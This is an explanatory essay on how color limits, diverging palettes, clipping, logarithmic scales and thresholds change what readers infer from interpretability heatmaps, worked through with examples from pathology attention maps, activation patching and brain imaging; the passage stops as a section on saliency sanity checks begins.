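Research on cancer diagnosis offers many recent examples of per-plot scaling. A digitized tissue slide can measure 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, so researchers cut it into thousands of small patches. The model gives each patch an attention weight, uses the weights to combine the patches into one summary, and classifies the slide from that summary. *ASMIL* (2026), a paper on making this attention more stable, describes computing the weights by applying a softmax to the raw scores of the slide's $N$ patches. The weights are therefore already relative before plotting, and adding 10 to every raw score would not change them. Their average is $1/N$, which is 0.001 for a slide with 1,000 patches and 0.00005 for one with 20,000. If both slides were plotted with the same limits on the raw weights, the larger one would look almost blank because it has more tissue.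 Multiplying each weight by $N$ fixes this by expressing it as a multiple of the slide's average. The scaled weights still don't show how strongly the model predicts cancer, so researchers have to report that separately.

These attention weights can be very uneven. *Exploiting Label-Independent Regularization from Spatial Patterns for Whole Slide Image Analysis* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a slide without cancer in which one patch received 91.3 percent of the attention. The other 1,738 patches shared the remaining 8.7 percent, averaging about 0.005 percent each. On a linear scale, this slide is blue with one red patch, and readers who take red to mean "tumor" would wrongly conclude that it contains one.

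Many tools avoid such bare pictures by coloring each patch according to its rank. Wu and colleagues cite CLAM, a widely used method for analyzing slides, which replaces each weight with its percentile:

$$P(s_i) = \frac{R(s_i)}{n} \times 100$$

Here $R(s_i)$ is the patch's rank and $n$ is the number of patches. In the slide above, the top patch would score 100 and the second 99.94, so they would look the same, although the first has more than ten times the weight of all the others combined. Wu and colleagues object that readers cannot undo this conversion and that it hides how uneven the attention is. The objection seems right to the extent that people read the map as showing how much each patch contributed. But the ranks do show the order of the other 1,738 patches, which the linear scale hides.

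Scaling each map to its own range also makes it harder to compare two models. Wu and colleagues found that the maximum weight on a slide was as high as 1 in the standard attention model and mostly below 0.1 in their own. With separate color limits, both models' maps would still have a patch in the top color.

In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, Li and Su (2026) compare their model's maps with those of an earlier model, TransMIL. They scale each method's scores linearly to between 0 and 1 within each slide before drawing the maps. They report that their model's maps have less "background leakage" and more continuous attention over tumors, and pathologists who reviewed the findings agreed that they were consistent with tumor-relevant regions.

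Per-slide scaling makes it hard to judge the amount of background by eye. Suppose two models both give healthy tissue a score of 0.2, and the lowest score in each map is 0. If the first model's highest score is 0.4, its background appears at 0.5, halfway up the palette. A single extreme patch can raise the second model's highest score to 2.0, which puts its background at 0.1 and makes it look clean.

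Li and Su also report Dice scores, which are better evidence than the pictures. Dice measures the overlap between marked and true regions, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. On slides where experts had outlined the tumors, their model scored 0.624, against 0.548 for the next best of eight methods. However, they applied the same per-slide scaling before marking every patch above a threshold as tumor. A slide with no tumor still has one patch with a scaled score of exactly 1, so any threshold below 1 marks at least that patch. The scaling therefore affects the measured results as well as the pictures, though it doesn't obviously explain the lead, because it was applied to all eight methods.

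*Deep Learning From Routine Histology Improves Risk Stratification for Biochemical Recurrence* (2026), a study of prostate cancer, also normalizes attention within each slide. It smooths the maps and shows only values of at least 0.5. The paper accurately describes the red areas as contributing strongly relative to other regions of the slide. But a doctor comparing two patients' maps might wrongly assume that the redder map means a sicker patient.

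Some comparisons between patients remain valid under this scaling. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *ME-Mamba*, picked the six highest-scoring patches from each slide and examined the cells in them. The cells looked only mildly abnormal in a patient who survived 131 months, while the nuclei were severely crowded in one who survived just under 10 months. Linear scaling within a slide doesn't change which six patches score highest, so the finding doesn't depend on the colors.

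Scaling each plot to its own range is more likely to mislead when researchers compare how widely attention spreads. *An Asynchronous Federated Learning Platform for Lung Adenocarcinoma Grading via Foundation Models* (2026) presents attention maps of two lung slides in the jet palette. High attention is concentrated within the tumor in the high-risk slide and spread across the tumor tissue in the low-risk one. If the color limits were set separately for each slide, a single extreme patch in the high-risk slide could push its other patches toward blue and make the attention look more concentrated than it would without that patch. A plot of the sorted attention weights for both slides would show whether the difference in spread is real.

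### Features and neurons

Researchers often want to know what a single neuron or feature in a language model responds to. A feature is a pattern of activity extracted from the model that ideally corresponds to one concept. They collect passages that strongly activate the neuron or feature and shade each word by the strength of the activation. A page of these passages is called a feature dashboard.

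If the shading is relative to each feature's own maximum, a feature that peaks at 50 and one that peaks at 0.5 both have fully shaded words. This is reasonable because shared limits on raw activations would compare numbers whose units differ from one feature to the next. Each feature adds its activation multiplied by a fixed vector to the model's internal state, so researchers can double all the feature's activations and halve its vector without changing the model. An activation of 2 with a vector of length 5 contributes as much as an activation of 10 with a vector of length 1. Multiplying each activation by the length of its vector gives a fairer comparison of size, though it still doesn't measure the effect on the model's answer.

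A single feature's activations share a unit, so a dashboard should use the same color limits for all of that feature's passages. Scaling each passage separately would make a passage that peaks at 0.3 look as convincing as one that peaks at 9. Many of the weakly activating passages might have nothing to do with the supposed concept, but the shading would no longer give readers a reason to doubt them.

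The same scaling can affect how a language model interprets activations given to it as numbers. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations of neurons in the older model GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 a list of words with an integer from 0 to 10 beside each one. Negative activations became 0, and the neuron's highest observed activation became 10. Their code rounds down, so any activation below a tenth of the maximum also became 0. If a neuron usually activates at around 8 but once reached 100, its usual activations would appear to GPT-4 as 0, the same as no activation.

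"Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models" tested each explanation by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, then calculating the correlation between the predicted and actual values. A high score is evidence that the explanation identifies when the neuron activates. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so an explanation of a neuron with very weak activations can score high as easily as an explanation of one with strong activations.

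## Signs, zero and diverging palettes

The color limits also determine which color a score of zero gets. This hardly matters on a sequential palette, but a diverging palette has a neutral middle color, and readers naturally take the hues on either side to mean positive and negative. This reading is correct only if zero is a meaningful reference point for the scores and the software gives it the neutral color.

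### What the sign and zero mean

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) states the usual convention for attributions, in which a positive score is evidence that what the classifier detects is present and a negative score is evidence against it. The method passes the classifier's output back through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the pixels. An output of 0 means maximal uncertainty, so researchers whose classifier returns a probability have to subtract 0.5 first.

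Requiring the scores to add up to the output doesn't determine their signs. Suppose a classifier adds two terms, 3 and −1, to get an output of 2. One rule divides the output in proportion to each term's absolute value, giving scores of 1.5 and 0.5. Another uses the terms themselves as the scores, 3 and −1. Both pairs add up to 2, but under the first rule no score can count against the prediction, which Bach and colleagues consider unrealistic for many classification problems.

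With integrated gradients, the sign of an attribution also depends on the baseline. Suppose a network detects a ball by its contrast with the background, and the image has just two pixels, one for the ball and one for the background. The output is |ball − background|, which is 0.8 for a dark ball (0.1) on a bright background (0.9). With an all-black baseline, the ball scores −0.1 and the background 0.9. With an all-white baseline, the ball scores 0.9 and the background −0.1. Both baselines give an output of 0, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, but the ball pixel appears as evidence against a ball in the first heatmap and as the main evidence for one in the second.

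A score of zero does not always mean that a feature is irrelevant. *What is relevant in a text document?* interprets a zero from Bach and colleagues' method as a sign that the word was not involved in the decision, but a word can also score zero because it raises the output through one part of the network and lowers it by the same amount through another. In integrated gradients, any pixel that equals its baseline scores zero, so with a black baseline, a black ball on a white background never shows up.

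In activation patching, a normalized effect of 0 means that the patch didn't change the logit difference. Some heatmaps instead show the patched logit difference itself, where zero means that the model favors both answers equally. If the clean logit difference is 3 and the corrupted one is −2, a patch that does nothing leaves the difference at −2. A palette centered on zero would show that cell as clearly negative, so the neutral color belongs at −2. A single logit has no natural zero because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the output.

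The sign of a score also depends on the direction of patching. The toy scores come from copying clean activations into a corrupted run, so a helpful head has a positive score. If a researcher instead copies corrupted activations into a clean run and plots the change in the logit difference, helpful heads have negative scores and heads that normally hurt the answer have positive ones.

Attention weights are never negative, so they need a sequential palette. PolicyViz's *your legend is a chart* (2022) describes the diverging palette as the one its author most often sees misused, usually in place of a sequential one. It also advises labeling the midpoint, which would help readers of patching heatmaps distinguish the two kinds of zero.

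Scaling data before plotting can also make the midpoint meaningless. To compare the evidence for two classes in one image, *SmoothGrad* scales each class's map to run from 0 to 1, subtracts one from the other, and plots the result from blue through gray to red. Suppose the same pixel has the highest score in both maps, 2 for "dog" and 0.02 for "cat". Both scores scale to 1, so their difference is 0 and the pixel is gray, although the "dog" score is a hundred times larger.

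### When the neutral color misses zero

Min-max normalization gives the neutral color to the middle of the range, even if that isn't zero. On prompt A the limits are −0.30 and 0.80, so the middle is 0.25. On a palette from blue through white to red, Head 1 is red and the other three heads are blue. Heads 2 and 3 have positive effects, but they are blue like the harmful Head 4.

Head 2 helps on both prompts, and five times as much on prompt A. But on prompt B the middle of the color scale is 0.015, so Head 2 turns red with a score of only 0.02. A reader comparing the panels would conclude that Head 2 hurts on prompt A and helps on prompt B.

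Zennit's defaults produce this error because they combine min-max limits with a blue-white-red palette. Its guide demonstrates the problem with a ripple pattern whose values run from −0.5 to 1, so white also falls at 0.25. The developers write that the result "gives the illusion of a shifted center" and makes the attribution look mostly negative. Kovesi similarly warns that many visualization packages shift and rescale data before coloring it.

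### Symmetric limits

The remedy is to set the limits equally far from zero. If $m$ is the largest magnitude among the scores, the limits are $-m$ and $m$, and a score's position on the palette is

$$c = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{2m}$$

Color limits that are symmetric around zero map zero to 0.5 and place scores of equal size and opposite sign equally far from it. Zennit does this when the user sets `symmetric=True`. According to its guide, this makes the red and blue intensities comparable and is usually the best choice when both signs carry meaning, as they generally do in attribution. Matplotlib offers the same mapping as `CenteredNorm`, and Captum uses symmetric limits whenever it shows both signs in one picture.

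Here are the positions for prompt A under min-max limits, symmetric limits, and a third rule that scales each side of zero separately (described below). Positions under 0.5 are blue.

| | Head 1 (0.80) | Head 2 (0.10) | Head 3 (0.05) | Head 4 (−0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max limits | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Symmetric limits | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Each side scaled separately | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

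Symmetric limits show every sign correctly and show Head 4 as a moderate effect. Separate plots are comparable only if they all use the same $m$.

Symmetric limits also waste colors when the scores lie mostly on one side of zero. On prompt A, no head uses the lowest 31 percent of the palette, and a plot with only positive scores would leave half of it unused. The gap between Heads 2 and 3 shrinks from 4.5 percent of the palette to 3.1 percent. Small differences are also harder to see because the arm from white to pure red covers only 47 units of lightness, while a gray palette from white to black covers 100. When no score is negative, a sequential palette that starts at zero is clearly better. When a few scores are slightly negative, symmetric limits make them almost white, which correctly shows that they are close to zero. A researcher who cares about those scores should plot them again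 with narrower limits.

### Scaling each side separately

A figure can also use the whole palette by keeping zero at the neutral color and scaling positive and negative scores separately, each by its own extreme. Matplotlib implements this as `TwoSlopeNorm`. In its example, −4,000 maps to palette position 0, zero to 0.5 and 10,000 to 1, so −2,000 and 5,000 are equally far from neutral.

On prompt A, this gives Head 4 (−0.30) the strongest blue and Head 1 (0.80) the strongest red. The signs are right, but blue deepens 2.7 times as fast as red, so a reader would reasonably think that Head 4 does as much harm as Head 1 does good. The plotting library Proplot controls this with a setting called `fair`. It is on by default, so color changes at the same rate on both sides of zero and some colors may go unused. According to Proplot's *DivergingNorm* page, users should turn it off only "with great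 care" because the result may mislead.

Scaling positive and negative scores separately makes weak scores on one side easier to find, and a good color bar can warn readers about it. DKRZ, Germany's climate computing center, shows two versions in its *Python* guide to asymmetrical color bars. The default bar has a nonlinear axis, which readers can easily miss if they look only at the colors. The other has a linear axis, so equal distances along the bar represent equal differences in score, and the side with the smaller range is visibly shorter.

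The same problem can arise across two panels. Captum can draw positive scores in green in one panel and negative scores in red in another. It computes a separate limit for each panel, so with prompt A's scores, Head 1 would be the darkest green and Head 4 the darkest red.

### Removing the signs

Plotting absolute values avoids the midpoint problem, because scores without signs can go on a sequential palette, but it hides the sign of each effect. Head 4's −0.30 becomes 0.30, which puts it at 0.38 on a palette from 0 to 0.80, while Head 2 is at 0.13. Readers who take a strong color to mean a helpful head would pick Heads 1 and 4 as the main source of the correct answer. If the effects simply added up, which real effects often don't, patching Heads 1 and 4 would restore 50 percent of the gap, while patching Heads 1 and 2 would restore 90 percent.

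A plot of absolute values shows which heads change the output most, but researchers usually need to know the direction as well. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that consistently lower performance. A researcher who finds half of the helpful heads and leaves out all the harmful ones may seem to have recovered the model's full performance, which Heimersheim and Nanda call an unsolved problem. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it can detect harmful heads, which probability-based measures can miss. Taking absolute values afterward removes the sign that distinguishes these heads from helpful ones.

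Absolute values can also make noise look like an effect. Suppose a head's score varies randomly between prompts, following a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 200 prompts, the signed scores average close to zero, but the absolute values average about 0.04, as large as Head 1's score on prompt B. Taking the absolute value after averaging largely prevents this, but it also hides a head that helps on half of the prompts and hurts on the rest.

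The case for removing signs is much better for raw gradients. A gradient's sign indicates whether brightening a pixel would raise the class score, not whether the pixel supports the class. In the two-pixel network above, the ball's gradient is −1 when the ball is darker than the background and +1 when it is lighter. A signed heatmap would give the two balls opposite colors, although the network detects both equally well.

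*SmoothGrad* makes this argument with the example of a dark ball and a white one. The paper reports that absolute values gave clearer pictures, judged by eye, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and it offers the argument as one possible explanation. It also describes a case where the sign is worth keeping. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are always white, so a positive gradient does indicate support for the class.

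The argument is weaker for integrated gradients, because their signs refer to a change in output from a stated baseline. It doesn't apply to patching effects. Removing signs can also change how similar two maps appear in a randomization test.

### What Grad-CAM discards

Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero because it is meant to find the regions that raise a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues expected negative regions to belong mostly to other objects in the picture. To test the choice, they drew a box around the strongest region of each map and compared it with the object's true location. On ImageNet's validation images, the localization error was 59.65 percent with negative totals set to zero and 74.98 percent with them kept.

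The size of that difference is puzzling. The box surrounds the largest connected region above 15 percent of the map's maximum. If the maximum is positive, every cell above that threshold is positive too, so setting the negative cells to zero should hardly move the box. The difference would make sense if the code first rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. In a map with scores from −1 to 1, rescaling would raise a score of 0 to 0.5, and a threshold of 0.15 would include every cell with an original score above −0.7. Part of the measured benefit may therefore come from how the maps were scaled.

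More recent results also favor dropping negative values when the aim is to locate an object. *DEX-AR* (2026), a paper on explaining models that describe images in words, sets negative gradients to zero before combining them. On LLaVA, this raised intersection over union (the overlap between the highlighted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area) from 24.54 to 33.05. The gains on two other models were only 0.65 and 2 points. These tests score a map by how well it covers the object, so they can't show whether the discarded values contained useful information about the model's decision.

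Negative values can be useful when a model gives two classes similar scores. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, a negative region on the "cat" map may show that the dog is lowering the cat's score. Grad-CAM shows that region the same way as an empty wall. Selvaraju and colleagues recover this information by reversing the sign of the gradients and drawing a second map of the regions that lower the score.

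In the extreme case, the map is all zeros. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) explains that this can happen when the feature maps' weights are negative, because the weighted total can then be negative everywhere. A reader would see a blank picture and conclude that there was no relevant evidence, when all of the evidence counted against the class.

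Researchers also disagree about when to remove negative values. In some newer networks, the feature maps contain negative numbers. *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans* (2024) argues that these can cancel useful positive signals, so it sets them to zero before adding the maps together. Suppose two feature maps, each with a weight of 1, have activations of 3 and −2 in one cell and 1 and 0 in another. Standard Grad-CAM gives both cells a score of 1, while the modified version gives them 3 and 1.

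*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) defends the original order. It interprets each cell's total as a Shapley value, which is a feature's average contribution over every sequence in which the features could be added. On this reading, the negative activation is part of the cell's contribution, and removing it early overstates the cell's effect. This seems right for a map meant to show net contributions. The modified version may still be better for finding every place where the network detected something, but it measures a different quantity, and changing the palette cannot convert one into the other.

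### Unequal arms and color blindness

Symmetric limits put positive and negative scores of the same size equally far from the neutral color, but one arm of the palette may still look stronger than the other. Kovesi gives pure red a lightness of 53 and pure blue a lightness of 32, so the blue arm gets much darker on a white background. Zennit's default palette uses these two colors. With limits of −0.80 and 0.80, the color for Head 4's score of −0.30 has a lightness of about 69, while the color for a score of +0.30 would have a lightness of 75. A positive head would need a score of about 0.38 to look as dark as Head 4.

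In the middle of the palette, lightness rises to white and then falls again, so a weak blue and a weak red can be equally light. Readers depend on lightness in small cells, so it is hard for them to see where the scores cross zero. The sudden reversal can also look like an edge in the data. Smoothing it removes the false edge but leaves a narrow band around zero where differences are harder to see. *Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures* (Rougier, Droettboom and Bourne, 2014) shows a blue-white-red palette hiding fine detail that a purple sequential palette reveals. Kovesi suggests a palette from blue through gray to yellow, which gets steadily lighter and so has no reversal.

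Red-green palettes are harder for color-blind readers to read. Captum's signed heatmaps run from red through white to green, and the strongest red and green have similar lightness (53 and 46). Strong evidence for a class and strong evidence against it can therefore look similar to these readers.

Captum's word shading makes negative words look darker than positive words of the same magnitude. In CIELAB, a color space designed to approximate perceived lightness, the strongest green (positive) has a lightness of 78 and the strongest red (negative) has 55. A word at −0.45 looks about as dark as one at +1. The lightness percentages in Captum's code suggest the opposite because they are HSL values, which don't match perceived lightness.

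A blue-red palette with balanced arms avoids most of these problems. Kenneth Moreland's 2009 paper, quoted on a University of Sheffield page about diverging palettes, recommends a "cool-warm" palette of this kind partly because it "behaves well for observers with color-deficient vision". The figure still needs a labeled color bar, because red means a positive score in Zennit and a negative one in Captum.

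## Clipping, thresholds and nonlinear scales

Min-max and symmetric limits both depend on the most extreme score in a plot, so a single unusual pixel can squeeze the other scores into a small part of the palette. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reports that outliers can make everything look about equally important in class activation maps, the family of image heatmaps that includes Grad-CAM. *SmoothGrad* reports that gradient maps, in which lighter means higher, can come out almost entirely black for the same reason.

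Low outliers also distort min-max normalization. Suppose a map scores 0 on the background and 5 on the object, but one stray cell scores −10. Normalization then puts the background at 0.67 instead of 0, so nearly the whole picture would pass a threshold of 0.5 and count as object. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021), a paper on finding objects with networks trained only on image labels, argues that extremely low values make it hard to use one threshold for every image. It proposes subtracting a percentile of the scores instead of the minimum.

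### What clipping merges

Clipping deals with outliers by setting the limits inside the range of the scores. Here are the palette positions of the four heads with limits of −0.1 and 0.1:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Prompt B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

On prompt A, Heads 1 and 2 are now the same red, although Head 1's effect is eight times Head 2's. Head 2's score is exactly at the limit, so the software hasn't clipped it. Head 4 (−0.30) gets the same blue as a head at −0.10 would. But prompt B becomes readable, because its heads now cover 25 percent of the palette, compared with 3 percent under limits of −0.80 and 0.80. The colors also still show every sign correctly.

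Researchers usually choose the limit by percentile instead of picking a number. The 99th percentile is the score that 99 percent of the pixels don't exceed. To see how much the choice of percentile matters, take an invented map of 100 pixels. Ninety-eight have scores of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.98, and the other two have scores of 10 and 20. With a lower limit of 0, four of the pixels get these positions:

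| Upper limit | Pixel at 0.50 | Pixel at 0.98 | Pixel at 10 | Pixel at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (20) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 99th percentile (10.1) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 95th percentile (0.95) | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Clipping at the 99th percentile barely helps, because it leaves out only one pixel in a hundred and this map has two outliers. Clipping at the 95th percentile makes the ordinary pixels visible, but it gives pixels with scores of 0.98 and 20 the same color. A reader would see a smooth gradient with a few strong pixels and could not tell that two of them hold 38 percent of the total score.

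Clipping at a percentile also affects the same share of pixels whether or not the map has outliers. On a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, clipping at the 99th percentile puts about 500 pixels in the top color. If the model relies on a 40-by-40-pixel object, those pixels could cover nearly a third of it.

Clipped outliers may be the pixels to which the model is most sensitive, rather than errors. *SmoothGrad* points out that researchers had already used pixels with unusually high gradients to make adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to fool a classifier. Clipping is reasonable for showing the shape of the highlighted region, but it removes the information needed to support a claim about how concentrated the evidence is.

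### Percentiles in papers and software

Saliency researchers were capping outliers by 2017. *SmoothGrad* cites Sundararajan and colleagues' work on integrated gradients for this improvement. It calls its 99th-percentile limit "sufficient" based on how the maps look. An experiment varied the clipping point for human readers only later.

Some later papers clip much more. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) gives every score below the 80th percentile the lowest color and every score above the 99th the highest. This clipping leaves four-fifths of each map blank, so the clean background is weak evidence that the method itself produces little noise.

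Percentile limits can also be shared, as in the barley example. *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) uses common limits based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of the distribution of values. In one example, several methods produce maps for a bird species as the model's confidence falls. The maps should fade too, but only the versions with common limits do. In another, the common limits put cats below the background level on a map for "dog", while the unscaled maps sometimes highlight random regions. These pictures are selected examples, but they are consistent with the arithmetic of shared limits.

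The main attribution libraries differ in how much they clip when the user changes nothing:

- PAIR's *Saliency Library*, from a Google research group, clips at a percentile in both of its display functions. Its sample code doesn't specify one, so anyone who copies it gets a clipped map without having typed a limit.
- SHAP, a library for attributions based on Shapley values, sets symmetric limits at the 99.9th percentile of the absolute scores. According to a copy of its plotting code on Snyk, a software-security site, it pools the scores of all the images and classes in one call.
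- Captum clips by share of the total absolute score, not by share of pixels.
- DIANNA, like Zennit, uses the full range and clips nothing.

Captum's `outlier_perc` setting defaults to 2, which means the top 2 percent of the total but is easy to misread as the top 2 percent of pixels. If the largest pixel alone holds more than 2 percent of the total, the limit is the maximum and nothing gets clipped, even though the setting is meant to handle such outliers. In the 100-pixel map, the pixel at 20 holds 25 percent of the total, so Captum would set the limit at 20 and leave the other pixels almost invisible.

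This is unlikely to matter for a pixel-level map of a photograph, where one pixel would need to score about 1,000 times the average to hold 2 percent of the total. It is more likely to matter for a 14-by-14 grid of Grad-CAM scores, where a cell would need to score only four times the average to hold the same share.

A palette can also clip scores. Captum's *TorchVision Interpret* tutorial defines one that goes from white to black over the first quarter of its range and stays black for the rest. With an upper limit of 0.80, heads at 0.20 and 0.80 would both be black, and Head 2, at 0.10, would be halfway between white and black. The tutorial draws a color bar, so a careful reader can see this. If someone copies the palette but leaves out the bar, readers can't see that the palette clips the scores a second time, below the upper limit.

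SHAP's pooled limits make the panels within one call comparable, but each call sets new limits, and the current SHAP documentation lists no argument for fixing them. One user explained the same image at several points during training to show a network forgetting an earlier task. The color scale changed at every plot, so the sequence made no visual sense, and the user proposed a fixed maximum in *introduce max_val parameter in image plot*.

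Documentation can also blur the difference between clipping a score and removing it. Google Cloud says its upper clipping setting "excludes" attributions above a percentile from the highlighted areas. A reader would expect the strongest pixels to disappear instead of getting the top color.

### Logarithmic and power scales

A nonlinear scale makes weak scores visible without merging the strong ones. If $m$ is the largest magnitude, a *power scale* raises each score's share of $m$ to an exponent $\gamma$:

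$$c = \left(\frac{|s|}{m}\right)^{\gamma}$$

An exponent of 0.5 takes the square root. A *logarithmic scale* gives equal ratios equal distances on the palette:

$$c = \frac{\log(|s|/t)}{\log(m/t)}$$

Here $t$ is the magnitude at which color begins. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so every logarithmic scale needs a choice like $t$. On a diverging palette, $c$ is the distance from the neutral color, and the sign of the score sets the direction.

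The next table applies these scales to prompt A, with $m = 0.80$ and $t = 0.01$. A value of 1 is the strongest red and −1 the strongest blue.

| | Head 1 (0.80) | Head 2 (0.10) | Head 3 (0.05) | Head 4 (−0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.38 |
| Linear, clipped at ±0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Square root | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.61 |
| Logarithmic | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.37 | −0.78 |

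Unlike clipping, the square root and the logarithm keep all four heads distinct and in the right order, but they exaggerate the weakest head most. On the logarithmic scale, Head 3 has more than a third of Head 1's color intensity, although its effect is only a sixteenth as large. Head 2 appears to have about half of Head 1's effect, but it has an eighth. An exponent above 1 makes the weaker heads look less important than they are. With $\gamma = 2$, Head 4 shrinks to −0.14 and Head 2 to 0.02, so only one head appears important.

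The choice of $t$ can noticeably change the colors. If color begins at 0.001 instead of 0.01, Head 2 moves from 0.53 to 0.69 on the color scale and Head 3 from 0.37 to 0.59, even though the scores and the upper limit stay the same. Matplotlib's symmetric logarithmic scale avoids the problem at zero by staying linear near it, but the user still has to choose where the linear part ends.

Logarithmic scales also enlarge noise in small values. A step from 0.01 to 0.02 may be only noise, but it covers as much of the palette as a step from 0.40 to 0.80.

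Logarithmic scales work well for positive scores that span several orders of magnitude. In the tissue slide described earlier, one patch had 91.3 percent of the attention, and the rest averaged 0.005 percent each. With a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 100 percent, that patch would be at 0.99 on the color map, which runs from 0 to 1, and an average patch among the rest would be at 0.14. The reader could see the large gap and still make out differences among the remaining patches. The color bar would need ticks at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and so on, because readers otherwise have no reason to suspect that equal steps in color are tenfold steps in attention.

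Clipping, thresholds and nonlinear scales change how a figure displays values. Computing an effect from logits instead of probabilities can also enlarge or shrink small effects, but it changes what is being measured.

### Hard thresholds

A hard threshold hides every score whose magnitude is below a cutoff. On prompt A, a cutoff of 0.10 shows Heads 1, 2 and 4. Raising it to 0.11 hides Head 2, and a reader of the new figure would think Head 2 does nothing. On prompt B, both cutoffs hide every head.

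With a relative cutoff of 20 percent of each prompt's largest magnitude, the figure shows Heads 1 and 4 for prompt A and all four heads for prompt B. A reader would conclude that more heads contribute on prompt B, even though all four contributions there are small.

Percentile cutoffs have a different problem because they always show roughly the same share of the image. TruLens' *Visualization Methods* documents a display that by default masks attributions at or below the 50th percentile and draws the masked parts of the image at 20 percent opacity. A model that relied on one small patch could still appear to use half of the image.

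Thresholds can also hide effects that are spread across many components. Suppose 40 heads each restore 2 percent of the logit difference and one head restores 10 percent. If the effects added up, the 40 weak heads would together restore eight times as much as the strong one. A figure with a 5 percent cutoff would show only the strong head, and readers would likely conclude that it alone is responsible.

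Thresholds can still be useful for outlining the strongest region, especially next to the full map. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023), a paper on whether image networks use the overall shape of objects, thresholds its saliency maps into black-and-white masks and also prints the full maps. *Feature Accentuation* instead uses a gradual cutoff, hiding the image where scores fall below one percentile, showing it fully above a higher one, and partially revealing it in between.

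### Fading weak results in brain images

Brain-imaging researchers have debated thresholded maps for years. A functional MRI study divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and computes a statistic for each, typically the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty. Figures conventionally show only the voxels that pass a significance threshold. In *Highlight results, don't hide them*, Taylor, Reynolds and colleagues (2023) argue that this hides most of a study's results and gives too much influence to an arbitrary cutoff. They want researchers to highlight the significant regions and show as much of the rest as possible.

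*Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this. Regions above the threshold keep their full color and get an outline, while weaker ones become more transparent as the statistic falls. In one of its figures, opacity falls with the square of the statistic:

$$\alpha = \left(\frac{|z|}{z_{\text{cutoff}}}\right)^2$$

A voxel just below the cutoff is then almost fully visible, and one at half the cutoff has 25 percent opacity. The same figure shows four different sets of results that look identical under a hard threshold, each with a single active spot on the right side of the brain. In one set the left side responds almost as much, in another it responds in the opposite direction, and in a third the spot is probably noise.

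The best evidence comes from NARPS, a project in which about 70 teams analyzed the same brain scans. The teams often disagreed on whether particular regions had responded, and many people cite the project as proof that brain imaging is unreliable. *Go Figure* compares maps from nine of the teams. With a hard cutoff at a statistic of 3, the maps look very different, and several are nearly empty. When values below the cutoff are faded instead of hidden, most of the maps show similar patterns at different strengths. One of the nearly empty maps does contain very little, but readers could not tell this from the version with the hard cutoff.

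The numerical comparison is less convincing than the pictures. Taylor and colleagues measure similarity by overlap for the thresholded maps but by correlation for the full maps, and correlation ignores overall strength. If one team's statistics were half of another's, the correlation would be perfect, yet the overlap above the cutoff could be zero. So part of the improvement comes from changing the measure. The teams agreed fairly well on where the brain responded but much less on how strongly it responded, and a yes-or-no conclusion depends on both.

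Another example uses data from 47 people, leaving out one person at a time. Leaving out one person reduced the number of significant clusters by 25 percent in one case and increased it by 18 percent in another, while the faded maps hardly changed. A researcher who averages patching effects over 200 prompts could run the same check by leaving out a few prompts and seeing which heads cross the cutoff.

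Critics object that showing weak results invites false positives and complicates a paper's story. Taylor and colleagues reply that the outlines still mark the same significant regions, and that readers ought to know when the background is messy. They add that putting the full data online isn't enough, because few readers will download it. These replies are sensible, but Taylor and colleagues argue from examples and don't test whether readers draw better conclusions from faded maps.

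The method needs changes before it suits a heatmap of attention heads. In brain images, gray anatomy shows through a faded color, so it looks different from a pale one. On a white page, with a palette that has white in the middle, fading a color makes it paler. With a cutoff of 0.15, Head 2 would get 44 percent opacity and look exactly like an unfaded head with a score of 0.044.

A teaching handout from AFNI, a brain-imaging software package, recommends coloring by effect size and thresholding by the statistic. This is useful for patching, where a few unusual prompts can produce a large average. Suppose Head 4 has an average of −0.30 with a standard error of 0.20, and Head 2 has an average of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.02. Dividing each average by its standard error gives statistics of −1.5 and 5. With a cutoff of 3, Head 4 fades to 25 percent opacity, while Head 2 stays opaque and gets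 an outline. On a white background, though, both cells look pale, at 9 percent of full blue and 13 percent of full red. Only the outline shows that Head 2's small effect is reliable, so researchers who fade cells below the threshold should also outline the cells above it.

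## The dispute over saliency sanity checks

Saliency maps of photographs tend to look sensible because the object a network classifies is usually the most conspicuous thing in the picture. A *randomization test* checks whether a map depends on anything the network learned by comparing two maps of the same image, one from the trained network and one from a network that has random weights or was trained on random labels. If the two maps are alike, the method can't reveal what the network learned.

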